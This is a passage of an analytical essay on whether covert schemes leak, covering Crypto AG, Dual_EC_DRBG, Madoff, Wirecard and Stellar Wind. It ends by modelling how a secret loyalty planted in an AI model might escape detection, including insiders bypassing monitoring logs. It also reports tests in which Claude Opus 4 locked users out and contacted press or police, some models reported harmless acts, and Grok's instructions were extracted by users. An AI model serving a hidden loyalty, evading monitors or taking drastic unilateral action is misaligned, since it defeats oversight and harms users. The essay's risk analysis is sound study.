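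The standard remained in place for six years after the 2007 talk. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that classified memos from Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST advised against using the method within days and later removed it. Reuters then reported that the security company RSA had taken $10 million from the NSA to make the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had ever meant to weaken its products.

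Someone else seems to have exploited the same weakness. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Outside researchers worked out that intruders had replaced Juniper's value of Q with their own in 2012. Cryptographers had been publicly suspicious of the method since 2007, yet the change went unnoticed for three years because few people were checking the value of Q in Juniper's firewalls.

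### Why silence is not enough

For an altered product, the outside discovery rate, d, depends on the number of examinations a year that could reveal the alteration, k, and the chance that each one succeeds, h. When both are small, d is roughly k × h.

If outsiders make one such examination every ten years, with a 90% chance of success, the yearly risk of exposure is about 9%. If they make ten a year, each with a 1% chance, the risk is almost the same, just under 10%. To make exposure more likely, more people need to look in the first case, and they need better methods in the second.

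The Volkswagen emissions fraud was of the first kind. Road measurements were rare, but the cheat was obvious once someone tested the right cars on the road. The people who knew could lower p by keeping quiet, but this did not affect k or h. Volkswagen tried to lower h by making the software better at recognising tests, but this could not help against measuring equipment in the back of a moving car.

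A product also remains available for examination after its makers come under suspicion, whereas a witness can forget or change their story. Regulators could retest the same Volkswagen on the rollers whenever they received an implausible answer, and the company could not destroy half a million cars as it could its own files.

Examining a product rarely shows who altered it or why. The road measurements showed that Volkswagen's cars polluted too much, and the curve in the random-number standard showed that someone could have kept a key. The public accepted that the alterations were deliberate only after inside information came out, through an employee's admission in the first case and Snowden's documents in the second. Domke's work suggests that examination can sometimes show intent too, since software that recognises an official test is hard to explain as a mistake, but he knew what to look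 for because Volkswagen had already confessed.

### The cipher company that belonged to the CIA

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold rigged cipher machines to governments for decades, even though the machines themselves could have exposed the rigging. The buyers employed cryptographers and had strong reasons to check.

In June 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, each taking half the shares. The CIA became the only owner in June 1994, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*. The NSA had already designed the workings of an electronic model that the company released in 1967. Crypto AG made secure machines for friendly governments and weak ones for the rest. The weaknesses could cut the time needed to break a message from months to seconds.

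Most of this comes from an internal CIA history that Miller described in *The intelligence coup of the century* (2020), a *Washington Post* investigation with German and Swiss broadcasters. People who were proud of the operation wrote the history. The Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported in GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) found errors in the history's account of Switzerland but had no doubt that the document was authentic.

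The company had more than 250 employees by the mid-1970s, of whom perhaps five to ten knew at any one time. Only one member of the new board knew, along with the chief executives and, later, a scientific adviser and some other managers. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the ownership behind shell companies, and according to the German history, its fee was more for its silence than for its work. Many more people knew outside the company, including officers of the NSA, the CIA and several European intelligence services.

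The company's own engineers were the greatest danger to the secret, because they could see the designs. One of them, Peter Frutiger, suspected that the company was working with German intelligence. On trips to Damascus he apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines, and the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. The chief executive, Heinz Wagner, fired him in 1977. The CIA was furious, because it would have preferred to keep him on the payroll so that he stayed quiet.

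The next year Wagner hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom the NSA considered too bright to stay unaware of the alterations. She and a colleague, Juerg Spoerndli, became convinced they could break one model by comparing just 100 characters of coded text with the original. Caflisch later designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA worried it would be unable to decrypt the messages. Fifty machines using her algorithm had left the production line before managers noticed, and the company sold them to banks to keep them away from foreign governments.

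Wagner eventually told some of the researchers that the company was not entirely free to do what it wanted. They took this to mean that the German government imposed limits, which seemed to calm them. In 1979 the spy agencies also recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, as the company's scientific adviser. He presented the NSA's designs as his own work, and his reputation discouraged the engineers from arguing.

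Caflisch and Spoerndli stayed for years despite their doubts. Spoerndli told Miller he had sometimes thought it might be better if "the good guys in the United States" knew what dictators were doing, which he now considers a poor excuse. Like the scientists at Biopreparat, he had found a justification that made silence easier. His suspicion was also easier to live with because he had no proof.

### A leak that led to a test

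In 1977 the company's former head of research and development, presumably Frutiger, correctly told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and built weaknesses into machines for export. With ten people in on the secret, this was one report in roughly 220 person-years between 1970 and 1992, close to the rates for the Pentagon Papers and Volkswagen.

The police asked the army's signals office for help. According to GPDel, the office recommended in 1979 obtaining a suspect machine from abroad and analysing it. It took until 1982 to get one from a neighbouring country. The next year the office concluded that it couldn't prove the accusation, but couldn't rule out tampering either, because the machine's circuits didn't match the user manual. It then turned its attention to the machines that Switzerland itself used.

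This is the best evidence against relying on examination to reveal that a product has been altered. Swiss experts had a genuine tip and a suspect machine but still could not determine whether it was rigged. The spy agencies had agreed, after Widman joined, that a rigged algorithm had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and that any weakness someone did find should look like a mistake. For outsiders, h was therefore low, even though the company's own engineers kept finding weaknesses.

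Widman also dealt with suspicious customers. When Argentina became convinced in 1982 that its machines had helped Britain in the Falklands War, he flew to Buenos Aires. He told officials that the NSA had probably broken an old speech-scrambling device but that their main Crypto machine remained unbreakable, and they kept buying from the company.

### Bühler's arrest and the long aftermath

In 1986 President Reagan justified air strikes on Libya by describing messages between Tripoli and its embassy in East Berlin. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines and became more suspicious of its own. In 1992 Iranian officials arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman, and held him for nine months. He could not reveal the machines' weaknesses or the CIA's role because he knew about neither. The company paid $1 million for his release, using money secretly provided by German intelligence.

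Compartmentalisation protected the secret while Bühler was in prison but put it at risk afterwards. The company dismissed him in 1993, and he began telling journalists about his suspicions. He had no stake in keeping a secret that had put him in prison for nine months. In 1994 Swiss television broadcast his story and an interview with Frutiger, whose identity it concealed. The chief executive, Michael Grupe, also appeared and denied what he knew to be true. According to the CIA history, his performance may have saved the operation.

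The police questioned Bühler again, along with 20 current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two of those questioned could describe any alleged tampering, and the rest had only heard rumours. The trail of ownership ended at a Liechtenstein foundation with German capital, and the police closed the case in May 1995 without learning who owned the company. That year the *Baltimore Sun* reported in "Rigging the Game" that NSA officials posing as consultants had met Crypto's staff in the 1970s. The officials had given their real names, which an employee wrote down.

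At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran, which had arrested Bühler, resumed buying almost at once. German intelligence found the risk too great and sold its share to the CIA. The agency kept the company until 2018, when it sold the remaining assets.

The operation was fully exposed in February 2020, two years after it had ended and almost fifty after the purchase. The journalists had obtained the CIA history and a German account from a source who let them publish only excerpts and who has not been publicly identified. An insider's documents settled the matter, as they had for Dual_EC_DRBG.

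The secret lasted longer for some groups than for others. Schneier (2020), a cryptographer, wrote in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that the story was not really news, because people had long known that the company rigged its machines for the Americans. Many specialists would probably have said the same by the late 1990s, so for them the secret lasted about 25 years. It lasted nearly twice as long for the general public and apparently for some customers.

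| Product | Probable knowers | First public evidence from outsiders | Exposure | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen diesels, on sale from 2008 | 50 to 150 | 2014, road measurements | 2015 | An employee, under pressure from regulators |
| Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard from 2006 | Unknown | 2007, mathematical analysis | 2013 | Snowden's documents |
| Crypto AG machines, under CIA and German ownership from 1970 | 5 to 10 in the company, many more in intelligence services | Mid-1990s, press reports that relied partly on insiders | 2020 | Leaked CIA and German histories |

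The table may make altered products look easier to expose than they are, because of selection bias. According to Miller's sources, the CIA secretly bought a second encryption company and supported a third. The two histories give no details about either company.

### People who discovered the secret and kept it

The Crypto operation lasted so long partly because of poor tests, and partly because some outsiders who learned the truth kept it to themselves. In the autumn of 1993, Swiss foreign intelligence established that American and German services owned the company and that it exported weak machines. The Swiss service then began collecting technical details so that it could read the messages too. When the federal police were investigating in the mid-1990s, the service told them it had no sign that foreign services were behind the company.

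Only the head of the Swiss service and one or two colleagues knew at any time, and no defence minister heard about it until 2019. When staff explained the matter to a director of the successor agency in 2017, he refused even to accept a written note. Other countries' services had been told about the original arrangement or worked it out, and some of them wanted a share.

Someone who finds a weakness in a cipher machine has a reason to keep quiet, because they can read other people's messages only as long as those people keep using the machine. The researchers who tested Volkswagen's cars had nothing to gain from secrecy and wanted to publish. Whether an outsider's discovery exposes a secret therefore depends on who the outsider is, as it did when Soviet spies learned about the atomic bomb.

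Customers also had reasons to keep quiet. The governments whose messages the CIA had read said very little in 2020, according to Swissinfo because any comment would have been an admission of negligence. A government that found a weakness in the 1980s would have faced the same embarrassment, and could have protected itself by quietly changing machines. This may be one reason so little evidence came from buyers. The Soviet Union and China were suspicious of the machines and never bought them, but their suspicion did not protect other countries.

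Buyers can also rely too much on each other. Andreas Linde, a Swedish entrepreneur, bought Crypto's international business in 2018. He had heard the allegations but dismissed them as "just rumors", partly because foreign governments still had large contracts with the company. He assumed they had tested the machines thoroughly and would have left if they had found anything wrong. Some of those governments may have kept their contracts because they assumed the same about each other.

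## Whether a disclosure stops the project

The CIA kept Crypto AG running for 23 years after the *Baltimore Sun* reported on the company's links to the NSA in 1995. People harmed by a covert project care more about when it stops than when it leaks. Stopping it usually takes exposure and then action by someone with enough power. An effective response is an action that ends the project or forces a real change in it. The dates of four well-known cases are good enough to measure how long each step took.

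### Tuskegee

The Tuskegee study began in 1932 and followed 600 Black men in Alabama, 399 of whom had syphilis. According to CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, the researchers told the men they were getting treatment for "bad blood", a local name for several ailments. They did not offer the men penicillin when it became available.

The researchers in the Tuskegee syphilis study deceived their patients but hid very little from other doctors. They published a major paper in 1936, and 127 Black medical students had passed through the study's unit by 1962. In the 1960s one doctor wrote to the Public Health Service to object and got no reply, according to EBSCO's *Newspaper Breaks Story of Abuses in Tuskegee Syphilis Study*.

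Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, filed an official protest on 6 November 1966 and compared the study to Nazi medical experiments. His superiors tried to talk him out of his concerns. He protested again two years later, and in 1969 the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) convened a panel to review the study. Most of its members were CDC researchers, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund (2022), a foundation that paid for the men's burials. The panel recommended continuing and local medical societies gave their support, so Buxtun's complaints left the study with more official backing than before.

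He then gave documents to the Associated Press, which published Jean Heller's story on 25 July 1972. The study ended nearly four months later, according to the Associated Press's *50th anniversary* (2022).

Buxtun told the press much the same thing he had told his superiors almost six years earlier, and some of it had been in print for decades. Most of the doctors who had read about the study apparently accepted its premise, but newspaper readers did not. The secret's duration, which Grimes used to estimate p, therefore owes more to the medical profession's indifference than to anyone's discretion.

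### Madoff

Bernard Madoff's investment business in New York was a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier clients with money from later ones. Very few people knew. American courts eventually convicted about fifteen people, including Madoff, and several of them denied knowing that the trades were fake. No insider is known to have reported the scheme before Madoff confessed in December 2008. If fifteen people knew about it for the sixteen years before his confession, their silence would have been unlikely with a yearly chance of disclosure per person (p) above 1 in 80.

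Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, told Congress that it took him four hours to see that something was wrong with Madoff's finances, according to The Washington Times (2009). He sent his analysis to the SEC in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. The last version listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

The SEC's inspector general counted six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008 (Kotz 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). The agency responded with two investigations and three examinations, but it never confirmed with an independent third party that Madoff was trading.

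SEC staff came close to uncovering Madoff's fraud several times. In 1992 they wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which tracks who holds American securities, but got them from Madoff instead. In 2004 and 2005 two SEC offices examined him at the same time, unaware of each other until Madoff told one of them. One team drafted a letter requesting independent trading data but didn't send it because the data would have taken too long to review. In the other examination, an official asked the institution that supposedly cleared Madoff's trades for its records. It replied that there had been no activity in his account during the period in question, and nobody followed up.

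In the terms used for altered products, h was close to 1, because a single proper check would almost certainly have exposed Madoff's fraud. But k was zero, because nobody completed one. The scheme ended when the financial crisis led clients to ask for about $7 billion that he did not have. As with some cartels, neither a leak nor an outside discovery brought it down.

### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, hired Pav Gill in September 2017 as its first in-house lawyer for Asia and the Pacific. Within months, two employees told him that colleagues were falsifying the accounts. During the internal investigation that followed, a compliance lawyer authorised copying a finance manager's emails, which contained evidence of forged contracts and invoices and nonexistent customers. The *Financial Times* later told Gill's story in a profile that the NZ Herald republished.

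Jan Marsalek, the executive responsible for the Asian business and later a chief suspect, then took over the investigation. Nobody suspended the staff involved. In September 2018 the company made Gill choose between resigning and being fired. He left with some of the evidence to protect himself but had no plan to use it. In October his mother, Sokhbir Kaur, wrote to several journalists under an alias without telling him, according to Singapore Management University (2023).

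The *Financial Times* published its first article based on this material on 30 January 2019. Wirecard denied it, but its shares fell by more than 40% in under three weeks, according to The Economist's *Shooting the messenger*. On 18 February the German financial regulator, BaFin, banned investors from taking new short positions in Wirecard, which it had never done for a single company. The same day, prosecutors in Munich said they were investigating a *Financial Times* journalist, as BusinessLIVE's *Germany bans Wirecard ‘shorting’ as prosecutors probe journalist* (2019) reported. BaFin also filed a criminal complaint against two of the paper's journalists. Reuters found that the prosecutors had received only Wirecard's own claims and a third-hand account from a convicted money launderer.

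In October 2019 the *Financial Times* published some of Wirecard's internal documents, and the company hired the accounting firm KPMG for a special audit to reassure investors. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify much of the Asian business. In June two banks in the Philippines, which supposedly held €1.9 billion of Wirecard's money, said the company was not a client. Wirecard filed for insolvency that month, 20 months after Kaur contacted the press.

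Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reports that a Munich court is due to give its verdict on Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two co-defendants on 14 January 2027. Braun says he was a victim of the fraud. Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026) reported that the judges called this claim baseless in September. Marsalek is still a fugitive.

### Stellar Wind

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush secretly allowed the NSA to monitor some Americans' international calls and emails without a warrant. The programme, known as Stellar Wind, also collected phone and internet records in bulk. It is one of the few secret programmes with an official count of the people told about it. According to the NSA inspector general's draft report, more than 190 people had been told in the first month, over 500 by June 2002 and 3,033 by January 2007. Most of the agency's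 operations staff could not see the president's order, so many of them had little basis for judging whether the programme was legal.

Some powerful people who knew about Stellar Wind objected to it. In 2003 Senator John D. Rockefeller, whom the White House had briefed, wrote to Vice President Cheney about his concerns. In March 2004 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the law prohibited the bulk collection of internet records. When Bush renewed the programme without the department's approval, several senior officials, including the director of the FBI, considered resigning. The NSA stopped that part of the programme on 26 March, but less than four months later, on 14 July, a secret court gave it essentially the same authority again.

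Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who prepared warrant applications, did not have clearance for the programme. He became suspicious because some applications followed a special route, meant to protect the secret, in which only the attorney general could sign them and only one judge could see them. In Frontline's interview *Thomas Tamm*, he recalled a supervisor telling him that she assumed the programme was illegal and did not want to ask.

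Tamm asked a Senate aide he knew whether Congress was aware of the programme, and she said she couldn't tell him. In spring 2004 he called Eric Lichtblau of the *New York Times* from a pay phone in a subway station. Lichtblau found him "maddeningly vague", according to The Ridenhour Prizes, because Tamm did not know what the programme did. But Lichtblau's colleague James Risen had sources in the NSA and the CIA, who did not know how the Justice Department was using the information. Compartmentalisation had kept Tamm and these sources from seeing the whole programme, but the reporters could combine their accounts.

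The newspaper had a draft by the autumn of 2004 and held it for more than a year. Greenway (2012) interviewed most of the people involved for *Anatomy of a Secret*. Officials persuaded the editors that publication could lead to deaths, and the editors also thought the reporting had gaps. Bill Keller, the executive editor, was wary because some sources wanted the story out before the November election to hurt Bush. He also recalled that the officials who tried to stop the story "confirmed every bit of it".

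No rival newspaper found the story during that time. The editors returned to it after Risen said he wanted to include it in a book. In December 2005 Bush appealed to the publisher in person at the White House. When Lichtblau heard that the administration was considering a court injunction, the paper put the story online on the evening of 15 December.

The article drew on nearly a dozen current and former officials. If an average of 1,000 to 2,000 people had clearance over those four years, about one in 350 to one in 700 of them talked to the *Times* each year. This is a rough guess, because Tamm had no clearance and some sources probably talked only because the reporters already knew part of the story. This rate is closer to the rates for corporate fraud than to Bletchley Park's. The case also shows that nearly a dozen people can talk to reporters before the public hears anything.

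The article changed the programme without ending it. One phone company no longer wanted to hand over records without a court order, so the government got one in May 2006. The eavesdropping came under court orders in January 2007, and the number of foreign phone numbers and email addresses under surveillance fell from 11,000 to 3,000. The NSA found this arrangement unworkable. Congress replaced it with a temporary law in August 2007 and a permanent one in July 2008, which Greenway thinks largely made the practices legal. The bulk collection of phone records continued until 2015.

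Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA when the programme began, maintains that it was always lawful. People who objected mainly to the lack of court supervision got part of what they wanted, but those who objected to the surveillance itself got very little.

### Where the time went

| Case | First specific warning | Press involved | Exposure | Effective response | Warning to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
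| Tuskegee | November 1966, Buxtun's protest | 1972 | July 1972 | November 1972, the study ended | 5 years 8 months |
| Madoff | May 2000, Markopolos's first submission | 2001, two sceptical articles | December 2008 | December 2008, arrest | 8 years 7 months |
| Wirecard | Late 2017 or early 2018, employees told Gill | October 2018 | June 2020 | June 2020, insolvency | More than 2 years |
| Stellar Wind | 2003, Rockefeller's letter | Spring 2004 | December 2005 | 2006 to 2008, court orders and new laws | 2 to 3 years |

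Most of the delay in stopping Madoff's fraud and Wirecard came before exposure. Both collapsed within days once the public believed the story, because they needed people to keep trusting them with money. Stellar Wind needed only the government's support, and it survived exposure because the people running it could change the law or persuade Congress to change it.

A delay of this kind can matter as much as the number of people who know. Suppose a project needs three years to achieve its aim, ten people know about it, and each has a 1% chance of telling an outsider in any year. The chance of a leak before the project succeeds is 26%. If an effective response comes two years after a leak, only a leak in the first year can stop the project, and the chance of one is just under 10%. The delay helps the conspirators about as much as cutting their number from ten to three would.

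The typical delay may be shorter than two years, because these cases are famous partly for how long people ignored the warnings, and cases that get a fast response rarely become scandals. Federal inspectors responded quickly to Erika Cheung, reaching Theranos in the same month that she wrote to them.

A delay also does more harm if it runs past an important date, such as an election. The *Times* held its story through the 2004 presidential election. Keller doubts that publishing it would have cost Bush votes, and thinks it might even have helped him, but voters could not take the story into account.

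### What made a warning effective

Documents helped because they made the source's character less important. Braun told analysts that he had "substantial doubt" about the whistleblower's story and suggested that someone malicious had leaked the files. That reply works well against a disgruntled former employee's word, but poorly against copies of the company's own emails. Gill thought that most employees who suspect wrongdoing cannot provide irrefutable evidence. He could do so only because a colleague had authorised the copying before Marsalek took control.

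Yet Markopolos had no internal documents and still made a convincing case, using figures that anyone could check. His warning failed because the SEC's staff did not understand it, although the agency had the power to demand records and Kotz found no sign that personal or financial ties had influenced them. The staff were inexperienced, sceptical of the complaint from the start, and willing to accept Madoff's answers when he contradicted himself.

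The Public Health Service understood Buxtun's complaint, but it was judging its own study. BaFin was independent of Wirecard but treated the reports as an attack on a German company's shares. In an interview on BaFin's website, its current head, Mark Branson, who joined after the collapse, acknowledged that it did not meet expectations. Journalists were independent but had no power to compel anyone, so they could only make it harder for others to do nothing.

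A warning is much more likely to work if it specifies exactly what to check and whom to ask. An outsider could test for the Wirecard fraud by asking whether the money was in the bank, and for the Madoff fraud by asking whether the trades had taken place. Wirecard's auditors accepted paperwork about the bank accounts for years, and the company collapsed within days once the banks themselves said the money was not there. The SEC could have asked the equivalent question about Madoff in 1992.

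### What an ignored leak still costs

Ignored leaks can still damage a covert project. Many private firms looked into Madoff, noticed the same warning signs as Markopolos and did not invest with him. The first Wirecard article cut the company's market value by two-fifths, and later ones forced it to accept the audit that helped bring it down. Crypto AG lost several customers because of the 1995 reports, even though the operation survived. Denying leaks also takes time away from a project's real aim and adds statements that someone may later disprove.

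A warning that an authority investigates and dismisses can strengthen a scheme. Kotz found that Madoff told hesitant investors about the SEC's examinations, and that the agency's failure to find fraud encouraged more people to invest. Investors could read BaFin's ban as a sign of confidence in Wirecard. The panel on Tuskegee gave the study's supporters a recent expert review to cite. In these cases, the first warning made a second one easier to dismiss.

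A leak seems to harm a project mainly when it reaches people who can withdraw from it, such as investors and customers. A complaint that stays in a regulator's files does the conspirators little harm, and it can't deter other people from starting similar schemes because they never hear about it.

Ignored leaks may also deter potential whistleblowers instead of wrongdoers. Gill lost his job, struggled to find another because of bad references, and suspected that someone was following him. Federal agents raided Tamm's home in 2007, according to JURIST's *Ex-DOJ lawyer was warrantless wiretapping whistleblower* (2008). In early 2019, an employee at another German company could see that prosecutors were investigating the journalist who had reported the fraud at Wirecard, whose executives were still in charge.

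## Whether a covert change to an AI model's loyalties would leak

Seizing power has always required many people's help. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson and colleagues, published by the research group Forethought in April 2025) argues that this has been a check on power, because soldiers, officials and employees can refuse to take part. AI systems that could do their jobs would weaken the check. If the systems also had a secret loyalty, governments and companies would unknowingly be giving those jobs to AI that served the plotters.

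The people who arranged the loyalty would still have to keep quiet about it. How many people would know depends on the company and the plan, so any calculation has to assume a number.

### The chance of a leak over two years

If we ignore discovery by outsiders, the simple model puts the chance of at least one leak in two years at 1 − (1 − p)^(2N), where N is the number of people who know the secret and p is each person's chance of leaking it in a given year.

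| Yearly chance that one person leaks | 5 knowers | 20 knowers | 100 knowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

The lowest rate comes from lawful state secrets that most of the people keeping them thought were justified. It lies between the upper limit for Bletchley Park, about 1 in 30,000 if 3,000 people knew, and the rate of Soviet spies at Los Alamos, at least 1 in 5,000. This rate might apply to a loyalty that an intelligence agency requested and the engineers believed would protect their country, but it is a poor fit for a few employees who made a model serve their boss.

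The 1% rate roughly matches the cartel data, assuming that 15 people knew of each cartel and that every cartel that ended had leaked. It is also close to the Theranos rate, corrected for undiscovered frauds. Most of the other cases of wrongful or disputed secrets, including the Pentagon Papers, Volkswagen, Crypto AG and Stellar Wind, suggest somewhat lower rates. At 1 in 300, which is nearer the middle of those cases, the risk of a leak with 20 people drops from 33% to about 12%.

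A rate of 5% needs unusual circumstances. The Walker spy ring involved a mistreated former wife and an accomplice who was losing his nerve, and its rate was between 2.5% and 5%. The rate can go far higher once prosecutors start offering deals, as it did in Watergate. A group that had quarrelled, or that included someone who never agreed to the plan, could plausibly reach 5% without any investigation.

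If the three rates are equally likely, the risk of a leak with 20 people is the average of the risks they give, which is 40%. Averaging the rates first and then applying the formula gives 55%, which is too high because a higher rate barely increases the risk once a leak is nearly certain.

A leak also has to come early enough to matter. If regulators or directors took a year to act on it, only a leak in the first year would stop a two-year project. At a p of 1%, the chance of a first-year leak is 18% for 20 people and 5% for five.

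### One researcher and a thousand agents

AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could replace many of the people a covert project would otherwise need. The best public example is the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which meant rewriting its proof so that a computer could check every step. Mathematicians expected this to take years, but Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents finished it in 11 days. The only mathematical input from humans was occasional high-level instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng.

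*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. The agents had some help, including 47 results from the first run and a list of 60 statements to prove.

Neither run was secret, but they show that one person can now direct technical work that used to need a large team. If agents cut the number of people who know from 20 to five, the risk of a leak at a p of 1% falls from 33% to 10%. If only one person knows, it is 2%. Recruiting is also safer when fewer people are needed. If candidates behaved like the Dutch students in the mailbox experiment, conspirators would have a 56% chance of finding five willing helpers before anyone reported them, and an 89% chance of finding one.

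The comparison has limits, because Anthropic's agents had a public goal and a program that could check whether each step was correct. No comparable check exists for a model's loyalties, so someone who wanted to be sure the change had worked might still have to consult other experts. Other employees could also notice a large, unexplained use of computing power.

AI agents could also remove the risk that a colleague works out the secret without being told. At Crypto AG, engineers who weren't in on the secret kept finding the weaknesses in the machines. An AI company that gave its engineers' work to agents would have fewer people who could make such a discovery, though the agents might report what they found.

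### Whether the agents would report it

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) defines whistleblowing by an AI model as an attempt to report information covertly, without telling the developer or the organisation using the model. The idea attracted wide attention in May 2025, when Anthropic released test results for Claude Opus 4. When testers gave the model evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, access to tools such as email, and an instruction to take initiative, it frequently took drastic action, which could include locking users out of their systems or writing to the press and the police.

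Agrawal and colleagues studied the behaviour more systematically later that year in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* They gave agents ordinary office tasks in which the files contained staged evidence of misconduct. Reporting rates varied widely between families of models. They rose when the instructions told the agent to act morally, and fell when the task was more complicated or came with a detailed workflow. The second result suggests that agents would be less likely to expose a secret loyalty at an AI company, where most technical work is complicated and follows a set procedure.

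Models also report harmless acts. In October 2025 Anthropic tested 14 models with Petri, an automated auditing tool, and found that some tried to report a company for acts such as putting sugar in sweets. An authority that received many such reports would soon stop reading them, and could then miss a true one.

These results cannot be converted into a yearly rate like p, because the experimenters placed the evidence where the agent would find it. An agent in a covert project might see only a fragment of the work, as most workers on the Manhattan Project did. The number of agents is also a poor guide to the risk of a leak. If each of 1,000 agents independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting a project, the chance of at least one report would be 63%. But copies of one model tend to respond in similar ways, so the chance could be much closer to the 1 in 1,000 for a single agent.

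Developers mostly don't want their models to contact outsiders. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because it does not consider their judgement good enough. It does ask them to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic, and compares this to a soldier or an official refusing an order. This directly addresses the worry in *AI-Enabled Coups*. But a refusal is weaker than a report, because the person who gave the order can try something else and nobody outside learns of the attempt.

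The models that insiders use would also have to refuse. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that AI companies have often not deployed safeguards on the models they run internally. If so, tests of public models may overstate how much resistance a conspirator inside a company would meet.

### Loyal staff and signed agreements

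Conspirators who needed human help would pick people they trusted. With the invented reporting rates from the earlier comparison, the chance that at least one of 20 people makes an outside report is 47% for ordinary colleagues and 7% for loyal recruits. But the recruits would also need rare skills, and some of the people with those skills joined the field because AI frightened them.

Money may keep employees quiet more reliably than loyalty does. Employees of AI companies can hold shares worth millions of dollars, and OpenAI once used such shares to discourage criticism. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign, although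 he believed his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Within days of the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so, and it released most former employees from the promise. In July whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements had also discouraged staff from approaching regulators. American rules already forbid companies to obstruct reports of securities violations to the SEC, but an employee who has just signed a threatening document may not know that, or may not want to test it in court.

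The dispute suggests both that people can be kept quiet and that secrets still leak. An unknown number of people signed the agreement and said nothing in public, so the threat of losing a fortune seems to have worked on them. But the agreement was itself a secret, and it came out through a journalist who had obtained documents. Hiding whom a model serves is also much more serious than hiding a contract, and people who would sign away the right to complain might still object to it.

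Ordinary confidentiality also helps conspirators. AI companies have legitimate reasons to hide their training methods, because competitors would copy them. Staff are therefore used to working on projects they can't discuss and to being refused information about other projects, so a restricted project that would attract curiosity at most companies may seem normal at an AI company.

### Colleagues, logs and testers

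The same workforce contains many people who talk when they are worried. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks from AI. In November 2026, more than two dozen sources spoke to Axios about the widening gap between AI's power and people's control over it, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

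This suggests that p would be higher at an AI company than in a cartel, but not by how much. Describing a fear that many colleagues share is less dangerous than accusing a named executive of a specific betrayal. Nobody knows how many other people refused to speak to Axios. A worried employee can also reveal a secret loyalty only after finding out about it.

Agents leave a much better record than human helpers, who can make plans in unrecorded conversations. In the 1,000-agent run, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a second monitor later reviewed each action. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that defenders may not need to understand what the agents do, because a person who wanted agents to change a model's loyalty would have to ask them to, probably in ordinary language. Reading employees' requests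 to the agents should therefore be easier than checking the work of agents that may be cleverer than their inspectors.

A log can expose a covert change only if someone outside the group reads it. The same post lists senior executives and technical leaders among the most likely culprits and notes that they can bypass monitoring. Its author is not confident that companies have the necessary records and controls. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on defending models against tampering, similarly warns that companies may underestimate the threat from their own insiders. The complaints at Volkswagen went to people who were in on the scheme, and an alert from a monitoring system could likewise go to someone involved in the change.

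Even an unread log makes a later leak more convincing. An employee who could show the instructions someone gave to a team of agents would be in a similar position to Pav Gill, who had copies of Wirecard's emails. Good logs might not change how often people talk, but they should raise the chance that talking leads to exposure.

Outside testers looking for a secret loyalty have one advantage over people looking for faults in general, because every secret loyalty has a beneficiary. The LessWrong post estimates that about 25 possible beneficiaries deserve serious attention, such as senior officials of major states and the heads of AI companies. Adding every insider with access to training brings the list to between 500 and 2,000. Testers could test for each name on either list. They could also give the same task to models from several companies and look for disagreements, because one conspirator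 is unlikely to have tampered with all of them.

This comparison becomes less useful if one company gets far ahead of its rivals, which the post considers more likely than not. Models from different companies also give different answers for many innocent reasons, and an unexplained difference is not proof, as the Swiss experts found with their suspect cipher machine. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls for technical research for this reason. Public scrutiny and market pressure can deal with a loyalty that a company declares, but a secret one is designed to avoid them.

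If each of five conspirators has a 1% chance of leaking the secret in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 5%. Testers, auditors and uninvolved colleagues are a bigger threat to the secret than the conspirators if their combined chance of finding the change is more than 5% a year.

### How quickly users noticed the changes to Grok

The closest real cases come from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. The company writes a system prompt for its chatbot Grok, a set of standing instructions supplied to the model before each conversation. In 2025 Grok behaved in unexpected political ways at least four times, and xAI blamed Grok's instructions for three of them.

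| 2025 | What happened | Who noticed, and how fast | xAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | The instructions told Grok 3 to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | Users who got Grok to display its instructions, within a week of its release | An employee made the change without approval |
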